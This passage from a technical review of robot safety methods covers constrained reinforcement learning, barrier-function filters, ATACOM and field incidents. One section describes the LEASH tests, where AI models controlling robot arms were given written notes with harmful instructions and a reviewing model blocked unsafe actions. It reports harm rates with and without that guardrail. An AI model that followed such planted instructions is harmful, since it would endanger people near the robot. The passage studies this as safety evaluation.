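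Updates guaranteed to keep the average cost within the limit would be too small to be practical. CPO makes larger updates, so it guarantees only a bound on how far the average cost can exceed the limit after each one. According to *TRC* (2023), CPO also solves for each update only approximately, treating reward and cost as if they changed linearly.

### Constraints as terminations

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, proposed a simpler method, constraints as terminations, which takes away future reward when the robot breaks a limit. At each step, the program calculates a fraction δ:

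δ = the largest value, over all limits *i*, of pᵢ × min(1, excessᵢ / worstᵢ)

The excess is how far the robot is over limit *i*, and "worst" is a running average of the largest recent excesses. The designer chooses pᵢ, the largest fraction of the reward that breaking this limit can remove. The program multiplies the reward for this step and all later ones by 1 − δ, as if the episode had ended with probability δ. The simulated robot keeps moving, so it can learn to get back within the limit.

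For example, Solo-12, the small four-legged robot in that study, has a torque limit of 3 newton-metres. Suppose the torque at one joint reaches 3.6, the worst recent excess is 1.2, and pᵢ is 0.25. Then δ is 0.25 × (0.6 / 1.2) = 0.125. If the excess lasts ten steps, or 0.2 seconds, the policy keeps about 26% of its later reward (0.875¹⁰).

Chane-Sane and colleagues raised pᵢ from 0.05 to 0.25 during training for most limits, but set it to 1 for "hard" limits, such as the ban on knee collisions. When they made every limit hard, the robot learned nothing, probably because it always broke some limit at the start and so never received a useful reward.

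Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, trained a simulated lunar robot with this method. They describe soft limits as strong preferences, not guarantees, and say that breaking a hard limit removes all later reward. But under the formula, that happens only if the excess is as large as the largest recent excess. If a foot force exceeds its limit by a tenth of the largest recent excess, it reduces the policy's later reward by only a tenth.

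They also found a flaw that affects any use of the method with negative rewards. If a step earns 1 point for the task and loses 1.5 for wasting energy, its total is −0.5. If the robot also breaks a limit and δ is 0.5, this halves the total to −0.25, so the violation improves the score. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues avoid this by rewarding low energy use instead of penalising high use, so no reward is negative.

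Severe violations are another weak point. Milosevic and colleagues analysed a related method in which the policy keeps a fraction e^(−λG) of its reward after a total violation of *G*. A policy that has already lost nearly all its reward gains little by making a bad accident less severe. For example, if λ is 1 and 10% of runs have a total violation of 5 while the rest have none, the average fraction kept is about 90.1%. If the total violation in the bad runs rises to 50, the average fraction is still 90.0%, although the average violation has risen from 0.5 to 5.

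### Tests on real legged robots

Chane-Sane and colleagues tested the Solo-12 robot on stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body. They trained each version of the policy four times and gave each trained policy ten attempts per obstacle, for 160 attempts per version. In the first version, following the commanded speed earned reward, and the robot succeeded in 79.4% of attempts and exceeded its torque limit 0.5% of the time. In the second, following the commanded speed was itself a constraint. Success rose to 90.6%, but the robot exceeded its torque limit 1.7% of the time.

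The first version was safer partly because it often would not climb the stairs sideways. The real robot mostly stayed within the limits, but nobody ran an unconstrained policy on it for comparison.

Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, adapted the method to the Unitree G1 humanoid. They set much tighter limits for the arms than for the legs, which have to react quickly to uneven ground. For example, the limit on joint acceleration is 20 radians per second squared for the arms and 600 for the legs and waist. The policy starts losing reward at 70% of a limit and, for the arms, loses 37.5% of its later reward at 85%, so it learns to stay some distance below the limit.

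On the real G1, they compared this policy with one trained by the original CaT method and one trained with ordinary penalties for jerky commands. Each figure in the table is an average over three runs.

| Measured on the real G1 | CaT | Smoothness penalties | Separate arm and leg limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper-body joint acceleration (rad/s²) | 3.77 | 3.82 | 1.75 |
| Lower-body joint acceleration (rad/s²) | 11.20 | 11.37 | 10.72 |
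| Head rotation on carpet (rad/s) | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Head rotation on gravel (rad/s) | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Head rotation on slopes (rad/s) | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

The drop in arm acceleration is large and probably real. On gravel and slopes, the differences in head rotation are small compared with the variation within each method. The comparison with CaT also partly reflects the choice of limits. Panchal and colleagues applied the loose leg limits to the whole body when they trained the CaT policy, so its training did not require the arms to stay as still.

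Training with ordinary penalties kept the policy within the limits nearly as well. In simulation, the policy with separate limits exceeded the arm acceleration limit in 0.10% of steps, compared with 0.15% for the policy with smoothness penalties, a difference within the margin of error. Panchal and colleagues didn't report how often the real robot exceeded any limit. All three average arm accelerations in the table are far below 20, but there could still have been brief peaks above that.

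The result closest to a safety outcome came from a test in which the G1 carried a 1.2-kilogram weight that was absent from its training. An operator had to step in to keep the robot stable under a comparison policy, but never under the policy with separate limits. The paper doesn't give the number of interventions.

In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), Roux, Chane-Sane and colleagues used CaT to train Bolt, a small two-legged robot with pointed feet and no arms. They tested it at least three times at each commanded speed and pushed it more than 300 times with a force-measuring stick, increasing the force until it fell. It resisted pushes from behind and from the sides better than pushes from the front. The results show that a policy trained under constraints can balance a very unstable robot. They don't show whether the constraints helped,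 because the study included no unconstrained policy.

Roux and colleagues also estimated the force on each foot and concluded that the limit on foot force held in practice, because the force averaged 90% of the robot's weight at all speeds. The average can't establish this, since the ground has to support a walking robot's weight on average over a full stride, whatever its policy does. Peak forces are needed to check whether the limit held.

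Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, defined the task entirely through constraints, with no reward. Their robot, Tachyon 3, has six telescopic legs with wheels and had to stand up from a random pose. The constraints required it to end in the right posture without falling over, touching the floor with its body or swinging a leg faster than 2 radians a second. A Lagrangian method set the penalty for each violation.

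The real robot stood up from all 19 poses tested, nine of them harder than those in simulation. If these count as 19 independent trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 15%. Ishihara and colleagues measured violations only in simulation, averaging ten runs for each set of constraints:

| Constraints used in training | Body contact with floor (%) | Fastest leg swing (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|
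| Final pose, no fall | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| The same, plus no body contact | 0.1 | 8.9 |
| The same, plus leg speed | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| The same, plus level body | 0.6 | 1.7 |

Forbidding body contact nearly tripled the fastest leg swing, which training didn't yet limit. Adding a leg-speed constraint fixed the swinging, but the body then touched the floor more often than it had before contact was forbidden. With only ten runs, some of these changes may be noise. Still, they suggest that a constraint can lead a policy to behave dangerously in another way, so designers should also measure quantities they haven't constrained. Under the final policy, the robot's body still touched the floor occasionally, even though the permitted probability was zero.

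### What simulation can establish

The lunar study by Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues was entirely simulated, so they could do what the hardware studies didn't and remove the constraints. Their robot was a four-legged Unitree Go2 with an arm on its back, walking under lunar gravity. They trained one policy with all the constraints and another with only the hard ones, which forbid falls, hard foot impacts and contact with anything but the feet. They then ran each policy for 5,000 ten-second episodes on easy terrain and measured the share of time spent over each soft limit:

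| Limit | All constraints (%) | Hard constraints only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Knee torque | 0.006 | 13.92 |
| Hip and thigh torque | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Joint speed | 0.0 | 4.89 |
| Distance of joints from normal posture | 6.45 | 38.60 |
| Walking speed | 11.58 | 22.66 |
| Foot slipping | 2.52 | 4.27 |

The difference in knee torque is far too large to be chance variation between episodes, which is good evidence that the constraints changed the policy's behaviour. The hip limit made no difference, apparently because the robot rarely came near it. When the researchers removed only the walking-speed limit, the time the robot spent above that limit nearly doubled, but most other violations changed little, so the constraints acted fairly independently in this study.

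Time over the walking-speed limit remained high because the policy often broke the limit to reach the target in time. The limit was 0.25 metres a second and the furthest targets were 2.5 metres away, so a robot walking at the limit would need the whole ten seconds to reach them. A designer who considers a speed limit essential shouldn't leave the policy free to exceed it to reach a target.

The policy with all the constraints broke no hard limit in 5,000 episodes, which puts the rate below about 0.06% per episode. That figure applies to one trained network in one simulator. The researchers seem to have trained each version only once, so the episodes can't show how much the results would vary between training runs. The percentages measure how long the robot was over a limit but not by how much.

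### Who the constraints protect

The constraints in these legged-robot studies mainly protect the robot. They limit torque to protect the motors, foot force to protect the legs, and tilting or collisions to prevent falls. Preventing falls also makes the robot less likely to land on someone nearby, but a robot can obey all these limits and still hurt a person.

The G1's upper-body speed limit is 1.5 radians a second. If only the shoulder moves at that speed, a hand half a metre away travels at 0.75 metres a second. With an effective mass of just 1 kilogram, the hand carries 0.28 joules, more than twice the limit of 0.11 joules for a blow to the face.

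The arm's torque limit of 4 newton-metres corresponds to a push of only 8 newtons at half a metre, so it could be more useful if the policy also stayed within it during contact with people. But Panchal and colleagues trained the robot to walk, not to touch people. A policy can keep torque low while the arms swing freely and still exceed the limit when someone blocks them and needs its protection.

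The lunar robot is trained with a limit of 1 newton on contact with its head, body and arm, which is closer to what protecting people would require. Since the simulation contains no people, the robot only learns to avoid hitting the ground or itself. A designer could add simulated people and keep the same constraint. ContactRL's comparison with CPO and SAC-Lagrangian included a simulated palm, but the CPO and SAC-Lagrangian policies never ran on the real arm.

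### Constraints for vision-language-action models

Policies that work from camera images are harder to constrain, because the program has to recognise dangerous contact without being given the positions of objects. *SafeDojo* (2026) describes a Lagrangian method for constraining such policies. A video model predicts what the camera would show if the robot made a proposed series of movements. One network classifies whether the predicted video shows success, and another estimates the probability that the robot touches an obstacle. Training favours movements that look successful and have a low contact probability, so the robot can learn without hitting real objects.

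The researchers compared it with several other methods on a simulated Franka arm with obstacles close to the target. In the table, SafeVLA is an earlier constrained method, and WMPO is the video-model policy without constraints. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of successful runs in which the robot also hit an obstacle.

| Training | Success (%) | Success without contact (%) | Successful runs with contact (%) |
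|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 52.1 | 39.0 | 25 |
| Video model, no constraint | 60.6 | 44.9 | 26 |
| SafeVLA | 54.3 | 45.0 | 17 |
| *SafeDojo* | 64.5 | 53.3 | 17 |

Both constrained methods, *SafeDojo* and SafeVLA, made contact with obstacles less common among successful runs. *SafeDojo*'s advantage over SafeVLA comes from completing the task more often, not from touching obstacles in a smaller share of its successes. When obstacles were placed farther from the target, a layout not used in training, each method completed the task without contact in about 49.5% of runs.

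The method also needs a well-chosen starting weight for its contact penalty, even though training adjusts that weight automatically. On one task, success without contact was 38% when the weight started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, too few to make up for a bad starting value. At the chosen setting, predicted contact was about half the permitted level, but the policy hit obstacles in at least 11% of all simulated runs. The paper acknowledges that meeting the limit in predicted videos doesn't establish that the robot will meet it in use.

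The researchers tested *SafeDojo*, SafeVLA and the other policies on real Franka arms in five tasks, one of which used two arms. *SafeDojo* had the best averages, with 76% success and 70% success without contact, so about one success in 13 involved hitting an obstacle. The paper advises caution because the number of trials was modest.

All the examples of unsafe behaviour came from simulation, and the real robot supplied only collision-free demonstrations. The hardware test therefore shows that some of the caution learned in simulation may carry over to a real robot. It provides little evidence about injuries, because the cost function treats a light brush and a crushing blow as the same event, and the obstacles were objects rather than people.

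### The case for and against

The main practical advantage of constrained training is that, unlike a safety filter, it needs no extra computation or model of the robot at run time. Solo-12's policy ran on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. A policy that has learned to move smoothly also needs less correction from other safeguards. And designers can set limits in physical units, such as newton-metres, instead of balancing a dozen reward weights by trial and error.

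Engineers still have to choose the limits. Panchal and colleagues set theirs by measuring how an existing policy moved, and note that different hardware might need new values. Like a filter, constrained training depends on a model of the robot, in this case the simulator. When Roux and colleagues left joint friction out of the simulator, the real Bolt robot collapsed as soon as they switched the policy on. A filter's model can be wrong too, but engineers can correct it without training a new policy.

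The strongest objection to constrained training is that nothing enforces the limits once training ends, as the H1's torque violations on hardware showed. A different floor, a heavier load or a person's hand can also put the robot in a state that training didn't cover. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues suggest adding a certified safety filter to provide the assurance that training can't.

Changing a limit usually means retraining the policy, unless it was trained with a range of limits, as in GentleHumanoid. Bolt, for example, needs one network for walking and another for jumping, because the two gaits require different constraints on foot contact. Training is quick, at 1 to 10 hours on one graphics processor for Solo-12 and about 12 for the lunar robot. Testing takes more effort, since the new network may behave differently in any situation and the old test results no longer apply. By contrast,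 an engineer can lower a speed cap in the motor controller by changing one number.

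## Filters that correct a policy's commands

Unlike constrained training, a safety filter corrects unsafe commands while the robot runs. It can limit a single joint while the rest of the movement continues, whereas a monitor can only let the policy continue or stop the robot. ContactRL's energy cap is a simple example of a filter. But most filters cover only dangers that someone has expressed as a formula.

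### Slowing down before the limit

Suppose a joint must not turn faster than v_max. A crude filter would wait until the joint reached that speed and then forbid further acceleration, which is too late if the motor takes a moment to respond. A control barrier function tightens the restriction gradually. For a speed limit, the function is the remaining margin:

h = v_max − v

It is positive while the joint is below its limit and zero at the limit. The filter requires that the margin never shrink faster than in proportion to its own size:

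dh/dt ≥ −λh

Since v_max is constant, dh/dt is minus the acceleration *a*, so the rule becomes a cap on acceleration:

a ≤ λ (v_max − v)

With a limit of 2 radians per second and λ at 10 per second, a joint turning at 1.8 radians per second may accelerate at no more than 2 radians per second squared. At 1.95 radians per second the cap is 0.5, and above the limit it is negative, which forces the joint to slow down. If the policy always commands the maximum allowed acceleration, the gap between the joint's speed and the limit shrinks from 0.2 to about 0.07 radians per second in a tenth of a second, but never reaches zero.

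Position limits need a more complicated rule, because a motor changes a joint's position only by first changing its speed. Muraccioli and colleagues use

a ≤ −λv + (λ²/4ζ²)(q_max − q)

where *q* is the joint angle and ζ is a damping setting of at least 1. With λ at 10 and ζ at 1, a joint moving at 0.5 radians a second toward a limit 0.1 radians away must brake at 2.5 radians per second squared or more. The rule works only if the joint isn't already approaching too fast. With these settings, its speed in radians a second must start at no more than five times the remaining distance in radians, or the joint can obey the rule and still cross the limit. The same formula, applied to the gap between two parts of the robot, prevents the robot from hitting itself.

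### Finding the nearest allowed command

For a single joint, the correction is simple. If the policy wants an acceleration of 5 and the cap is 2, the filter commands 2. If the policy wants 1, the filter changes nothing. On a humanoid, torque at one joint also moves the others, so the filter has to choose all the accelerations together. It does this by solving a quadratic program:

minimise ‖a − a_policy‖² subject to a ≤ λ (v_max − v) and all the other limits

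Each limit is a linear inequality, so the allowed accelerations form a region with flat sides, and exactly one point in it is closest to the policy's command.

Which safe command is closest to the policy's depends on how the designer measures the difference. Muraccioli and colleagues tested one version of their filter that changes the policy's torques as little as possible and another that changes the resulting accelerations as little as possible. The acceleration version relies more on the model of the robot's masses. In simulation, it kept accelerations 14% closer to the policy's than the torque version did, but on the real H1 this advantage shrank to 1%. It also changed the torques by an average of 12.4 newton-metres, compared with 2.6 for the torque version. The torque version is therefore the better choice for a robot whose model is inaccurate.

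### The effect of an inaccurate model

The filter limits the acceleration that its model predicts, and the real one may differ. If the difference is never more than δ, the margin obeys dh/dt ≥ −λh − δ, which gives

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−λt) − (δ/λ)(1 − e^(−λt))

The first term fades with time, so the joint can exceed its speed limit by at most about δ/λ. If δ is 1 radian per second squared and λ is 10, the overshoot is at most 0.1 radians per second, or 5% of the limit in the example. For a position limit, the corresponding bound is 4ζ²δ/λ², which is 0.04 radians here, or about 2.3 degrees. A larger λ reduces the overshoot, but it lets the joint keep accelerating until it is closer to the limit, which leaves the motors less time to respond.

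On the H1, the model was still inaccurate after Muraccioli and colleagues adjusted it for an error of more than 8 kilograms in the robot's mass. They therefore added a disturbance observer, a program that estimates outside forces and model errors from the difference between predicted and actual movement. Its estimates lag, especially when a foot hits the ground, and they think the lag probably contributed to the remaining violations. They don't report a value of δ for the H1, and they give the number of violations but not their size, so the measurements can't confirm that the overshoot stayed within the bound.

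### Tests on a humanoid and an arm

The one-minute hardware runs on the H1, with a CaT-trained policy, also included the acceleration version of the filter. The table shows violations per second:

| Limit | Policy alone | Filter, torque version | Filter, acceleration version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

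Nearly all of the 92% reduction is in torque violations. Capping each motor's torque, which needs no barrier function or model, would probably have removed those violations too, but the hardware test didn't try this. The filter may not have affected joint speed. Over a minute, the rates correspond to about 63 speed violations for the policy alone, 48 for the torque version and 79 for the acceleration version. Differences of this size could be chance even if the violations were independent, and chance is a more likely explanation because several violations probably came from the same footstep. The conditions were also gentle, since the operator commanded a walking speed of zero and the robot only drifted.

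The results on the Kinova arm were clearer. In a test of normal work, the arm moved back and forth ten times between two targets 20 centimetres apart, and the filter changed its path by less than half a millimetre. In a second test, the arm started from the posture from which the policy alone had driven a joint past its limit and triggered a shutdown. Both versions of the filter kept the joint within its limit and prevented the shutdown. This is direct evidence that the filter can prevent a real failure, but the test covered only one posture, on an arm that is bolted down and much easier to model than a humanoid.

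### Falls instead of violations

Muraccioli and colleagues ran 200 simulated trials per controller. Each trial ended when the robot fell, when 60 seconds had passed, or when the robot broke a limit, for example by moving a joint 1 degree too far or 5% too fast.

On flat ground with aggressive walking commands, 84% of trials with the policy alone ended at a joint limit and 16% in a self-collision, after a median of 2.59 seconds. With the filter, every trial ended in a fall, after a median of 3.10 seconds for the torque version and 2.96 for the acceleration version. The paper describes this as about 20% longer survival. However, the unfiltered policy stayed up for about as long when violations didn't end the trial. The filter therefore prevented the violations that would otherwise have ended trials first, but it seems neither to have caused nor delayed the falls.

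A fall is much more dangerous to somebody standing beside the robot than a brief violation of a joint limit. A joint that turns 5% too fast adds about 10% to the energy of a moving limb, and a joint that goes a degree too far mainly strains the gearbox. A falling humanoid can release more than a hundred times the energy limit for a blow to the chest. A robot near people should therefore exceed a torque limit for a moment if it can't stay upright otherwise.

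The H1's filter can't make that trade-off, because balance isn't one of its constraints. It only limits joint position, speed and torque, and prevents self-collisions. Enforcing these constraints can still protect people indirectly, mainly by preventing shutdowns. On the Kinova arm, the violation triggered a shutdown, and a humanoid whose motors shut down will usually fall. Muraccioli and colleagues suggest ranking the limits, with position and collision ahead of torque and speed. For use near people, the ranking should also include balance.

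### When no command satisfies every limit

Limits can conflict. If a joint must brake at 3 radians per second squared to stay within its range but its torque limit allows only 2, the quadratic program has no solution and the proof no longer applies.

In the H1 simulations this happened only on uneven ground, in about 5% of cases with the torque version and 11% with the acceleration version. The researchers tried two responses. One switched the joints to damping, so that they only resisted movement, and the other returned control to the policy with a cap on torque. The choice made no measurable difference, and the robot typically lasted 10 to 11 seconds with either response, as it did without the filter. Falls ended 42% to 53% of the filtered trials, so on this ground the filter didn't convert every violation into a fall. The conflicts arose under severe disturbances, so the guarantee is most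 likely to fail when the robot is already in trouble.

A joint-limit rule can require more braking than a motor can deliver. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *VRA* that a motor's supply voltage limits how hard it can brake at high speed, and that its braking grows stronger as it slows. A filter that assumes constant braking strength may therefore start braking too late. *VRA* calculates which accelerations the available voltage permits and passes those limits to the robot's other programs. In tests on single motors and on a four-legged robot with wheels, this reduced vibration near the joint limits. Zhang and colleagues stress that it isn't a safety guarantee, because a robot whose motors can meet the current braking demand may still be unable to stop later.

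### Learning how far the robot strays from its commands

The H1's filter needs a model of every joint. *SHIELD*, the filter that kept a walking G1 away from people, doesn't, because it corrects the walking command sent to the policy instead of the joint commands the policy outputs. It treats the robot as a point that moves at the commanded velocity plus an error. A neural network learns the distribution of that error from about six minutes of walking data for each controller. The researchers used it with both Unitree's own controller and a learned policy.

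The barrier function *h* grows with the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the filter limits how fast its expected value may fall:

E[h at the next step] ≥ α × h now

The program sets α, a number between 0 and 1, from the risk the user permits over a fixed number of steps. A lower permitted risk or a less predictable robot raises α, so the robot turns away earlier.

In controlled tests with fixed obstacles, the G1 clipped them when it simply followed its planned path. An ordinary barrier-function filter, which didn't account for the walking error, either let the robot hit an obstacle or made it take almost twice as long to reach its goal. With *SHIELD*, the robot passed the obstacles without contact. The paper doesn't report the number of hardware trials, either in these tests or among pedestrians, so we can't estimate a failure rate.

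The guarantee also covers only short intervals, each a tenth of a second (ten steps of 0.01 seconds) in the paper's simulations. If the user permits a 1% risk per interval, the bounds for one minute add up to 600%, which places no limit on the risk over that minute. Keeping the one-minute bound at 1% would require a permitted risk of about 0.0017% per interval. Violations in simulation were well below the permitted risk, so the real risk may be much lower than these bounds. But the proof covers only a single obstacle, and the model has no term for the obstacle's own movement, so the guarantee doesn't apply when somebody walks toward the robot, which is the most important case near people.

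### Action spaces with built-in limits

A designer can also avoid corrections by making sure that every possible network output corresponds to an allowed movement. Kiemel and Kröger (2022), in *Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors*, have the network output a number *u* between −1 and 1 for each joint. A program calculates the lowest and highest accelerations that will let the joint stay within its position, speed, acceleration and jerk limits from then on. It then maps the output onto that range:

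a = a_min + ½ (1 + u)(a_max − a_min)

If the range runs from −6 to 2, an output of 1 means an acceleration of 2 and an output of 0 means −2. Even an untrained network that outputs random numbers can't break these limits.

Whether the robot collides or exceeds a torque limit depends on all the joints together, so the mapping can't rule out either. The program therefore checks each tenth of a second of movement and the braking path that would follow, much as a reachability shield does. Unlike the shield, it also checks torque, and it assumes that obstacles stay still.

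Kiemel and Kröger tested the method on a simulated two-armed humanoid that had to reach as many targets as possible in eight seconds. Without the check, the trained policy's arms collided in 64.8% of episodes. With the check, the same policy had no collisions, but the check overrode it in 23% of steps and it reached a fifth fewer targets. A policy trained with the check reached 17.6 targets, compared with 18.6 for the policy without it, and was overridden in only 7% of steps. It had no collisions in 900 episodes, which puts its collision rate below about 0.3% in that simulator. The arms came within 2 millimetres of each other, although the check was meant to keep them at least a centimetre apart.

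On a real KUKA iiwa arm, the researchers turned a monitor so that it blocked a target the robot had reached before. The arm braked and stopped short of the monitor. *Online Generation of Safely Executable Robot Trajectories Using Reinforcement Learning* (Kiemel, 2024) extended the method to moving obstacles with a network that estimates the risk of each action. That version reduces collisions but no longer rules them out.

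Some designers train with a filter and then remove it. In *HULK* (2026), a humanoid's policy trains with a barrier-function filter and earns more reward when the filter corrects it less, but the real robot runs without the filter. The paper acknowledges that the filter's guarantee doesn't apply to the policy alone. The robot therefore runs a constrained policy, which has the same weaknesses as others of its kind.

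### ATACOM

ATACOM ("acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold") is the action-space method that researchers have tested most on hardware. For one joint at a distance μ from its limit, the joint's position and μ always add up to the limit, so the possible pairs of values form a line, and the pair can move only along it. With more joints and limits, the line becomes a curved surface, the constraint manifold. At each moment the program calculates which directions run along the surface and restricts the policy's commands to them.

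The program also shrinks movements near a limit. In the one-joint case, a commanded speed *u* becomes

v = u × s/√(1 + s²), where s = e^(βμ) − 1

With β at 10, the joint moves at nearly the full commanded speed when it is 0.3 radians from its limit, at 86% of that speed at 0.1 radians, and at 10% at 0.01 radians. ATACOM uses only simple matrix calculations and does not need to solve a quadratic program. If the limits conflict, it still returns a compromise, but one that breaks at least one limit.

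The first version appeared in 2021. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) extended it to mobile robots, manipulation and interaction with people, and a 2024 version learns its constraints from data. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues then used the method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024) to let a policy keep learning on a real robot. Their KUKA arm had to shoot an air-hockey puck into a goal without driving its mallet into the table or exceeding its joint limits. The policy scored in 87% of simulated attempts but initially in only 12% of real ones. After 3,000 practice shots over about 24 hours, it scored in 71% of real attempts, compared with 30% for a conventional planning program. The largest constraint violation in the test rounds stayed close to zero.

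This is strong evidence that built-in limits can make learning on hardware practical, because a policy that is still exploring would otherwise probably hit the table. The researchers didn't run the real arm without ATACOM for comparison. In a simulated version of the task, 0.1% of episodes had a violation when the model of the arm was accurate. Violations increased when the model overestimated how fast the arm could move.

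Moving obstacles are harder for a filter to handle than stationary ones. Liu and colleagues simulated a robot among ten obstacles that followed fixed paths at up to 1.5 times the robot's top speed. The robot reached its target without a collision in 87% of runs when it had the obstacles' exact velocities, in 58% when it estimated the velocities from noisy positions, and in 24% when it treated the obstacles as stationary. A robot that tracked people with a camera would also have to estimate their velocities.

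*Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (Tölle, Gruner and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of ATACOM with π0 on a real Franka arm that put fruit and balls in a box. The policy sent 15 commands a second, and the ATACOM layer adjusted them 60 times a second. Without the layer, the arm often hit the table or knocked over obstacles, although its training demonstrations had been safe. Tölle and colleagues report that every run with the layer was safe. The layer increased the average task time from 23 to 25 seconds. The success rate changed little, though it rose in the easiest task because the arm no longer ran into the table. They report rates instead of numbers of runs, so we can't put an upper bound on failures. The test also covered only known objects, because they drew the bounding boxes around the obstacles manually, so it doesn't show how well the layer would avoid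 a hand that reaches in.

The formula above slows movements away from a limit as much as movements toward it, so a joint 0.01 radians from its limit retreats at only a tenth of the commanded speed. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fixes this by ignoring any limit that the robot is moving away from. Policies learned faster as a result, and the guarantee is unchanged if the model is perfect. The change could also matter near people, because an arm that has come too close should be able to back away quickly. So far, Magliano and colleagues have tested the change only in simulation.

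### Guardrails that judge what an action means

A barrier function can keep an arm from hitting a bowl of water, but not from dropping a phone into it. Learned guardrails address such dangers by having a second AI model review what the robot is about to do. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built one for robot arms controlled directly by general-purpose AI models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

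The reviewing model uses the camera images to score each proposal for safety, and the program blocks any proposal that scores too low. The model reviews the user's instruction first, then each action, and finally certain steps that can't be undone. Unlike a barrier-function filter, it doesn't calculate a safer alternative, so the controlling model has to propose one.

The tests included tasks that a robot should refuse, surprises such as a cat jumping into a laundry basket, and written notes with harmful instructions. Near misses, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand, counted as harm. Each simulation result comes from 276 runs and each hardware result from 13.

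| Model controlling the arm | Harm in simulation, without guardrail | With guardrail | Harmful real runs, without guardrail | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | not tested | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | not tested | not tested |
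| Grok 4.7 | not tested | not tested | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

Four models had no harmful real runs under the guardrail, down from a combined 12 in 52, and the drop is unlikely to be chance. For each model alone, 13 runs without harm are still compatible with a harm rate of up to 21%. The reviews may not account for all of the drop, because Zhu and colleagues also gave the controlling model the reviewer's written safety rules. In simulation, the first review blocked only about half of the unsafe instructions, and the controlling model refused the rest. A test with the rules but no reviewer would separate the two effects.

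The reviews added less than 2% to task time, but during a long movement the program pauses for review only before the gripper opens or the robot pours something. Much of the harm that remained with GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 came from unsteady motion, and both models struck the table on the real robot. A guardrail that judges the meaning of an action is poorly suited to preventing such collisions, whereas ATACOM largely prevented them on the Franka arm.

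The tests also don't show that a robot with the guardrail can work safely close to people. Two of the 13 real tasks involved moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing a person a small knife. None of the four models with a clean record completed either task, with or without the guardrail. In many of these runs the arm never began the movement, which partly explains why these two tasks caused no injuries.

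## What use outside the laboratory shows

Most of the tests described so far lasted minutes or consisted of dozens of runs. A factory robot working two shifts runs for several thousand hours a year, so field use could reveal failures far too rare to appear in laboratory tests. But records of operating hours, stops and injuries are scarce for robots controlled by learned policies, and the best-documented field failure of a safeguard comes from driverless cars.

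### Humanoids, inspection robots and picking arms

Most humanoids at work today operate inside work cells that keep people out, as Agility's Digit does when it carries totes in warehouses. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to leave their cells within about 18 months. Until they do, a year without accidents is mainly evidence that the fence or light curtain works, so it is weak grounds for predicting what the policy would do with a person within reach.

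Figure AI, a Californian company, is one of the few makers to have released any numbers. By the company's account, its Figure 02 humanoid ran for about 1,250 hours in a trial at BMW's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Even if nothing dangerous happened in that time, the rule of three would only put the rate of dangerous failures below about one in 420 hours, which is far short of what level d requires.

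Figure's other published result comes from homes. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026), the company said its robots completed 237 of 420 household trials (56%) in 30 homes they had not trained in. The completion rate is a useful measure of ability, but it doesn't measure how hard the robots touched anything or how often somebody had to stop them. Nobody outside the company has tested its home demonstrations.

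Figure may be able to do much better. Its founder, Brett Adcock, said in November 2026 that the company had well over a thousand robots on a campus with 700 to 800 staff. If a thousand robots ran for eight hours every working day, they would accumulate about 2 million hours a year. Eighteen months without a dangerous failure would then be enough to support a failure rate in the range of level d. To show this, the company would have to record every incident and publish the robots' operating hours and how close people were to them.

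Legged inspection robots patrol factories, power stations and building sites, often where people also walk. Boston Dynamics has added a policy trained by reinforcement learning to the walking controller of Spot, its four-legged robot. Spot's cameras help it avoid obstacles, and an operator can cut its motors. The company also tells users to stay at least two metres away while the robot is operating, a safeguard that works only if people follow it.

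Learned picking arms in warehouses usually work behind fences or light curtains. In many of these systems, the network only chooses where to grasp an item and a conventional program plans the arm's movement, so a bad output usually leads to a dropped parcel rather than an unexpected swing. There seems to be no public record that gives operating hours, stops and injuries together for either picking arms or inspection robots.

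Conventional robots have been in use for longer. US workplace death records from 1992 to 2017 include 41 deaths involving robots. Most of the robots were fixed in place, and in most cases the robot struck the worker while moving under its own power, often during maintenance. Fences kept people out during normal work, and workers were in danger when they went inside the fences.

That lesson also applies to learned control, because a fence, a door switch or a lock on the power supply works the same way whatever program drives the motors. The injury rates don't apply, because workers learn where an arm with a written program will go next, and an arm running a learned policy is harder to predict. A policy that fails often also gives people more reasons to enter the cell, unless the robot can recover without help.

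### How a pull-over dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 metres while pulling over. Cruise's cars used machine learning, though not necessarily reinforcement learning, to predict the movements of other road users. Pulling over was itself a safeguard, meant to bring the car to a minimum-risk condition after a collision.

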